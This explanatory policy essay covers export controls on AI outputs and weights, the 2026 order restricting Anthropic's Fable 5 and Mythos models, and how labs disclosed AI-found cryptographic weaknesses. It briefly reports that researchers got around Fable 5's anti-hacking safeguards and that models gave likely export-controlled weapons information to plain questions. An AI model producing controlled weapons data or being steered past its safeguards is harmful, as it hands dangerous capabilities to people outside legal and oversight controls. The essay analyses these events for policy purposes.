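For other weapons, the export rules matter more. They define "technical data" and "technology" by what the information is for, so they can cover a model's text as well as an engineer's drawing.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, of whether AI models produce export-controlled information. The institute asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of military items. An expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the arms export rules helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled in at least one category, although the testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards. The institute keeps the categories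 secret.

Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and a convincing design that doesn't work might not count as technical data under the law. The test shows that models can produce text an expert would treat as controlled, but not how often they do or how much the text would help a weapons programme.

Under the EAR, the export rules for dual-use goods, liability falls on the exporter, defined as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. The foreign user is the recipient and so can't be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the best candidate is the company that built the model, runs it and gave the user access. The civil penalties don't require fault, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

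Because the company's own model composed this information, the company is not much like an email provider, which carries other people's messages. That weakens any objection that the company, like an email provider, never decided what was sent. Responsibility is less clear when another business has built a product on the model, since each company then controls part of what the user can do.

A better defence would be that the information was already public. This will often be true, because models learn largely from the open internet, but the defence may still fail. The model may have combined or extended scattered facts into something nobody has published. Also, under the ITAR, the State Department's arms rules, information is public only if it was released through certain channels, such as bookshops and libraries, so information that is public under the EAR may not be public under the ITAR.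 A reply to one user isn't itself a publication, even if anybody can use the model.

Under the EAR, the company could usually remove the need for a licence by posting the answer on a public website.

### Why the model can't check its own answers

An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled. The decision also depends on who receives it:

| Who receives the same answer | Likely treatment |
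| --- | --- |
| An American in the United States | Not an export |
| A Canadian in Canada | May need no licence |
| A South African in the United States | May be a deemed export |
| A Russian in Russia | May be prohibited |

Users can lie about their nationality and hide their location. Even with honest users, the model would have to check whether its answer had ever been published, which requires a literature search and some legal judgment.

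If a company blocked every subject on the control lists, which cover much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, its customers would probably switch to a foreign model. Just Security proposes that the government set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, and account for what foreign models can already write. This is more realistic than expecting a company to catch every controlled sentence. Officials would still have to test foreign models for weapons data, and the results would themselves be hazardous.

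Companies can more easily control use by their own staff, because they know their employees' nationalities and can log what they ask. However, staff may use unreleased models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards, and an answer that gives a foreign employee controlled technology could be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors already manage this risk with written technology control plans, which cover matters such as staff screening, training and audits.

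The rules have the least effect on open-weight models. If a user abroad runs a downloaded model on a personal computer, the answer never crosses a border. Any export happened when the developer released the weights, and published information is usually exempt from the EAR. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

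### Inventions that never reach the patent office

The Invention Secrecy Act wouldn't affect the hypothetical answer if the company kept it in-house or posted it online instead of applying for a patent. The rules on inventorship give companies a reason not to apply. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that only a human being can be an inventor under American law. The patent office's guidance, revised in November 2025, treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. Someone who only gave a model a broad goal and noticed that the result was useful probably hasn't conceived the invention.

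A company whose invention has no human inventor can't get a valid patent, so trade secrecy becomes more attractive. The more of the inventing an AI system does, the less likely the patent office is to see the invention. If the company files anyway, the screeners could presumably still recommend a secrecy order, because they look at what the application discloses, even if it is bound to be rejected.

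The Atomic Energy Act requires whoever makes certain nuclear inventions to report them, even if no one applies for a patent. It's unclear who must report an invention when an AI model did most of the inventing.

### The order to withdraw two models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict entire models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of its restricted Mythos model, with safeguards against use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon reported a way around those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

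On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

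The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

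On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

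### Whether the order was legal

Commerce often sends companies private letters saying that a particular export needs a licence, especially for chips going to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several weak points:

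- The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item. The letter didn't say which item Fable and Mythos were required for.
- Since 2009, the department had advised that using software on someone else's server isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.
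- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner in the world.

The letter also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). The power may be the government's best argument, because Congress wrote it for technologies that aren't yet on any list, but it doesn't establish that access to a hosted model is an export.

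No court has ruled on these questions. Legion, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued in June after it lost access, but dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

The government might have a stronger claim over the hypothetical answer than it had over Fable 5. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the department's advice on hosted software applied only if the foreign user received no code or controlled technology. A user who receives controlled weapons data in a chat window has received controlled technology, so the exemption wouldn't help the company. The June order didn't identify any such answer and cut off the whole service, including a vast number of harmless conversations.

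Anthropic doesn't object to the government being able to block unsafe models. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. An emergency power has to work faster than ordinary rulemaking, but it could still require officials to give reasons and let a judge review them soon afterwards.

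### Guidance since June

No such process is public yet. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner still could not say which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

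In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers need a licence to export these chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Remote Access Security Act still hasn't become law, so the department's authority for parts of the rule is uncertain. The rule doesn't address whether a model's answer is an export, and neither export agency appears to have published guidance on that.

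The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the administration had never enforced. That rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government thought no model had yet reached. It exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

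### How other countries' rules apply

Other countries' rules are no clearer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in 2026 that many governments don't know how to apply export controls to AI. A model can count as software or as technology. If it counts as software, it is controlled if a control list names it or if it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. If it counts as technology, it is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. Governments differ in how they interpret these phrases and how strictly they apply them.

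A general-purpose chatbot would rarely meet either test. A model trained on a military's own labelled images to recognize targets might, because the choice of data shows what the developer wanted the model to do. Catch-all rules can also cover unlisted models intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The public-domain exemption covers most openly released models.

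SIPRI is mainly concerned with models that become part of weapons and surveillance systems, not with what a chatbot tells its users. It suggests that governments explain how they interpret the two phrases and add specific AI technologies to the control lists. Neither step would settle who counts as the exporter when a model answers a question. Enforcement would also remain difficult, because officials can't see a file or a conversation cross a border and may need digital forensics to prove that it did.

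### Free speech for outputs and weights

In the United States, the hypothetical answer also raises a First Amendment question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a model has no speech rights of its own but that the people who use it do. A person who writes a pamphlet with a model's help is still speaking, even if the model changes the message somewhat. Readers have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, although the senders had no obvious claim to First Amendment protection.

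The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AI outputs aren't protected speech. Mark and Scher partly agree, since merely hearing a noise doesn't make it speech. For weapons data, the dispute may matter less than it seems, because it would be strange to protect an AI's answer more than the same answer written by a person. The government could still invoke the Atomic Energy Act or the export rules against that person, who could make the arguments that *The Progressive* made.

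Mark and Scher think weights have a weaker claim to protection than training algorithms. Engineers discuss algorithms with each other, but nobody reads a model's billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program meant for machines, which the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion didn't protect. The Third Circuit's February 2026 ruling on gun files supports them, because it denied protection to code that only makes a machine work. But a model produces language, so banning its weights restricts far more expression than banning a printable gun file.

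Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was not protected speech. The June order had none of these. It applied "until further notice" and left Anthropic to apply for a licence.

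### Proposals to classify AI research

Controls on answers and weights don't stop a researcher from publishing a better way to train models. Mark and Scher examine a proposal to let government agencies classify some AI research, including private research, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons information. The aim would be to keep methods for building very dangerous systems from rival states and criminals.

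A government ban on publishing academic or company research would probably face serious legal challenges. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim such a large power under an old law. Academic papers are protected speech, and company research probably is too, though perhaps less strongly. The ban would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Prosecutions could also reveal more of the secret information.

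The requirement of immediate harm would be hard to meet. A more efficient training method harms nobody until someone uses it to build a model, the model turns out to be dangerous, and someone misuses it or loses control of it. Judge Warren blocked publication in the *Progressive* case despite a similar gap between publication and harm, but his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has practical problems as well. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have indirectly helped keep bombs from terrorists, but control of uranium and plutonium probably did more. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and governments can restrict those without classifying any papers. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, whereas Chinese companies now publish models only months behind American ones. An American secrecy law wouldn't bind those companies, and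 many of the researchers it did bind would be foreign citizens, who would have trouble getting clearances.

Classification would probably affect the leading companies least, because they already keep their best methods as trade secrets. Universities and independent safety researchers would lose more, because they depend on published work to study how models fail. The case for secrecy is therefore weak for AI research in general and strongest for a specific method that few people know and that would make a dangerous capability much easier to build.

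## When an AI system makes the dangerous discovery

In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in several cryptographic systems, and the companies running the models had to decide whom to tell. American law gave them little guidance. Officials could not normally classify the findings because they were private, and the officials who screen patent applications for secrecy never see mathematics that nobody tries to patent. The companies published some results in full and have revealed almost nothing about others. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that people often confuse the published results with the undisclosed ones.

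| Finding | Threat to systems in use | Who heard first | What the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK, July | None, because nobody had deployed it | Its designers, the US government and some companies | The full attack, with demonstration code |
| Weakened AES, July | None, because the real cipher is stronger | The US government and some companies | The full attack |
| Lattices, November | None at present | A group of cryptographers and the US government | Four papers with proofs |
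| Undisclosed weaknesses | Real, though officials see no immediate and widespread danger | The US government | That they exist |

### The July attacks

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to prove that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that even a quantum computer couldn't forge. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious flaw. Anthropic reported in July that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 at the prices customers pay. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, which is 67 million times less. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. But HAWK's main attraction was its small size, and it would have needed keys twice as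 long to be as secure as intended. The designers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

The second attack concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles a message by repeating the same operation, called a round, ten times in the version that Anthropic studied. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. Still, nobody could carry it out, because the target would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

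Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners, and then published everything. It had little reason to withhold anything, because the competition exists to find flaws before anyone depends on a scheme, and the AES result endangered nobody. Anthropic also asked, but didn't answer, what researchers should do when a model finds a flaw in a system that people are using.

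### The lattice papers

A lattice is a grid of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. Both use structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes them efficient but may also help an attacker. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers based on the work of an unreleased model. One describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. The other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

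The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning its running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*) with the problem size *n*, while that of an exponential attack grows more like 2^*n*. At *n* = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 10^30 steps instead of 10^301. But the constants matter a great deal. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The speedup also applies when each component gets larger, while the standards gain security from additional components of a fixed size.

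The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) has 21 independent members, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will matter in practice. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that can switch schemes quickly. CIRG also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture.

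Several of CIRG's members had seen the results on 16 November, so the embargo lasted two weeks, and it partly failed. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of a paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Nobody can calculate the text from the hash, but anyone can use it to check a guess. Someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning, presumably this way. The timeline comes from thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

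By then, rumours that AI had broken encryption had been spreading for days. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, publicly reassured people that the result didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The mathematician Elliot Glazer argued that the papers had never needed an embargo. That is easier to say now than on 16 November, when few outsiders had been able to check whether a small change would make the attack practical. Kobeissi's complaint is stronger, because Anthropic could have said which systems were safe without describing the attack.

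### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Different findings alarmed the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported the flaws to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

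Axios gave a fuller account the next day, in an article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. At least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected. They hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private talks had begun in the summer. In July, Anthropic had described the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found, so it probably made the later discovery within the next four months.

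On 2 December the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies didn't say which. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but expected criminals and hostile states to get similar abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately.

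Outsiders can't check the official assessment. The agencies made it with the companies that found the weaknesses, and Soghoian understands that the other people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, posted one brief statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. The best outside confirmation comes from another government. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as quoted in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. CIRG could publish its own view of the lattice papers, but no independent panel has reported on the undisclosed weaknesses.

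### The reported request to pause

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to do any further work only in small teams that coordinate with the agency. HeadTopics, summarizing a German report based partly on the *Financial Times*, says the request came before the public rumours and was linked to a discovery other than the lattice result. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), and the labs appear to be continuing their tests. Nobody has reported that the NSA threatened to force the labs to comply, though the government had made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

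There are good reasons for such a request. Axios reported that intelligence officials worry about China stealing the work, and the labs are responsible for their own security. If the labs know of a weakness but have no practical attack, stopping there leaves no finished attack for a spy to copy. The systems at risk will also take years to replace. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to upgrade the least urgent ones. Meanwhile, the NSA says, adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later, so an attack stolen next year could expose messages sent this year.

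The most prominent objection comes from *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies, but not slower research. She argues that cryptography is trustworthy largely because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also thinks nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop an adversary from making them.

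Her first argument fits HAWK well, since the attack removed a weak scheme before anyone relied on it. It is less convincing for a system that billions of people use, because publishing an attack does harm until users have replaced the system. Her second argument is true but incomplete, because a pause could be worthwhile even if it delayed adversaries by only a few months.

Defenders also learned of the weakness through research, and nobody would be moving deadlines forward now if the labs had stopped looking in the spring. But defenders needed to know only that the weakness existed, and they would still know that if research paused after the discovery. Goldwasser's argument is therefore stronger against stopping the search for weaknesses than against stopping work on turning a known weakness into a usable attack.

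The NSA still has the conflict of interest it had when it reviewed cryptography papers in the 1980s, because it also breaks foreign codes. But in this case it has publicly urged people to abandon old systems, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to keep exploiting them.

### How long such a secret could last

GCHQ kept the possibility of public-key cryptography secret for more than six years. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months. They didn't specify whether they had found the same ones, but rediscovery is probably much faster when several labs have similar models. The HAWK attack used mathematical tools that specialists already knew, so another lab could well have found it.

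The first example of the survival model, exp(−(*r* + *l*)*t*), used a rediscovery rate of *r* = 0.3 per year and a leak rate of *l* = 0.1. If *r* rises to 2, meaning that outsiders find the secret twice a year on average, the secret's expected life falls from 2.5 years to less than six months.

| Time needed | Who is aiming for it | Secret survives, *r* = 0.3 | Secret survives, *r* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
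| Four months | Cloudflare, for most critical systems | 88% | 50% |
| Seven months | OpenAI and Anthropic, for their own systems | 79% | 29% |
| One year | | 67% | 12% |
| Four years | US agencies, for key exchange in their most important systems | 20% | 0.02% |

Both values of *r* are invented, but the comparison suggests that a deadline of 2030 is useless if rediscovery is this fast. Leaks would hardly matter in that case. With *r* at 2, perfect security would raise the chance that the finding stays secret for a year only from 12% to 14%, and telling enough extra defenders to double the leak rate would lower it only from 12% to 11%. A lab that expects quick rediscovery should therefore be more willing to share the finding with people who can use it to make repairs.

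In the model, any rediscovery ends the secret, which is too pessimistic here. Both labs told the same government and kept quiet, so the second discovery did no obvious damage. The more useful rate is how often a hostile state or a careless developer would make the discovery. That rate could be much lower than 2, at least while rival models remain months behind.

### Restricting the ability as well as the result

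When GCHQ kept Clifford Cocks's papers secret, its rivals had no access to the person who had made the discovery. An AI discovery is harder to contain because anyone who can run the same model has a chance of getting the same result. The person who directed the HAWK work had studied theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. If a lab had hidden the attack but rented out the model, a customer with $100,000 to spend might have found it too.

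OpenAI and Anthropic appear to recognize this. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will sometimes block honest work, because designers test their own schemes by trying to break them. Letting models attack only proposed schemes and weakened ciphers would help those designers, but techniques that break a seven-round version of AES could one day lead to an attack on the full ten rounds.

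Controls on objects become useful again when an AI system makes the discovery. A discovery that fits in a short paper is nearly impossible to take back, but the model that made it is a very large file, and running it for long enough takes a lot of advanced chips. If the labs are right that a real break would need much more computing power, getting that power is an obstacle that governments can see and partly control. This obstacle will shrink as models get more efficient.

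### What a warning gives away

The owner of a flawed program usually needs to know the details of the flaw to fix it. Here, people can switch to existing replacements that don't share the weaknesses, without knowing what is wrong with the old systems. This makes withholding the details much easier to justify. Withholding them still does some harm, because an organization that can't replace everything at once would like to know which systems to replace first.

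The warnings seem to have sped up repairs. Eight companies endorsed the official guidance on the day it appeared. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and aims to finish most critical systems by the end of March, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. OpenAI and Anthropic moved their upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027. Some of this work was already well advanced. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with post-quantum protection at about 70%.

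The same announcements give attackers clues. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some commonly used by websites and cryptocurrencies. The guidance didn't say that anyone had weakened them, and none had been approved for national security systems anyway. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard. A quantum computer would threaten all of these methods, so their removal doesn't show where the new weakness is, but it would give a rival looking for it a short list of places to start.

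Knowing that a result is possible can help even when an AI model does the research. Mythos at first kept reporting that nobody could improve on existing attacks against AES, and it produced nothing new until a researcher told it to look for harder ideas. The successful attack took a billion tokens of output. People who know that two labs have succeeded have good reason to keep their own model working after it reports failure.

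Staying silent might not have hidden much either. On 25 November, a week before the official warnings, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the labs were holding back major cryptographic discoveries.

### Proofs that few people need to read

Secrecy normally makes a result harder to check, which was one of the objections to redacting the bird flu papers. Formal proofs partly solve this problem in mathematics, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Anthropic published machine-checked proofs with its lattice papers, but the method could be even more useful for a secret result. A few reviewers could read the exact statement of the theorem and run the checking program on a secured computer without reading the proof.

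This would also save a lot of work. Mythos developed the AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. But the reviewers would still have to check that the theorem means what the lab thinks it means, and its statement may reveal the principle of the attack. A theorem about how an attack scales also doesn't show what resources the attack would need against a real system. CIRG had to estimate those separately, with help from AI models.

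An attack that runs in practice is easier to demonstrate, because a reviewer can create a new key, give the lab only the public part and see whether the lab recovers the private part. Cryptographers can go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers verify that someone has a valid result without seeing it, though they still learn that it exists. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Google kept a breakthrough in quantum computing secret to prevent misuse, and the decision backfired.

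### Getting source code back from finished programs

AI can also recover know-how from an artefact. Software companies usually sell only the object code that computers run, and keep the source code secret. Object code lacks most of the names and comments that explain what each part does, so even a skilled person is slow to reconstruct the source code from it. Volunteers took nearly two years to do this for *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 Nintendo game, and finished in 2021.

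AI models now make it much faster to rebuild source code from object code. The task suits them because they can check their own work by compiling the rebuilt code, comparing the result with the original and trying again until the two match. Even a perfect match doesn't show why the designers chose one method over another, so the model recovers the design more completely than the designers' skill.

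Suppose a laboratory wants to release a program that designs proteins but keep its most hazardous method private. Distributing the program without the source code used to be fairly safe, because few people had the patience to take it apart. AI tools that reverse engineer software are removing that protection, and trade secret law usually doesn't forbid reverse engineering. The laboratory would do better to offer hosted access. The same tools also help defenders, such as a hospital that depends on an old program whose maker has gone out of business.

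### A checklist for a lab

A lab whose model has found a serious weakness could work through these steps, several of which should happen at the same time:

1. Secure everything that contains the finding. The model's transcripts and working files may explain the attack as well as the final paper does.
2. Check that the finding is real, using a test key or a machine-checked proof so that few people have to see the method.
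3. Find out who uses the affected system and whether a replacement exists. If nobody uses it, tell its designers and publish.
4. Measure how easily others could find the same thing. A cheap way is to repeat the Livermore bomb experiment with older and publicly available models in place of the physicists.
5. If a model that customers can already use gets close, add safeguards before announcing anything.
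6. Decide whether to stop. Evidence of a weakness may be enough to start repairs, and a finished attack is one more thing to steal.
7. Tell the people who can organize repairs. Include some independent cryptographers, so that a spy agency isn't the only outside judge of how serious the weakness is.
8. Write a public statement on the first day, in case of a leak. It should make clear which systems are safe.
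9. Keep a record of the systems that the model failed to break and how hard it tried. CIRG has asked labs to share this, and it would help people choose replacements.
10. Choose an event that will end the secrecy, such as the replacement of most critical systems, and repeat step 4 with each new generation of public models. If one of them finds the weakness unaided, warn the remaining users immediately.
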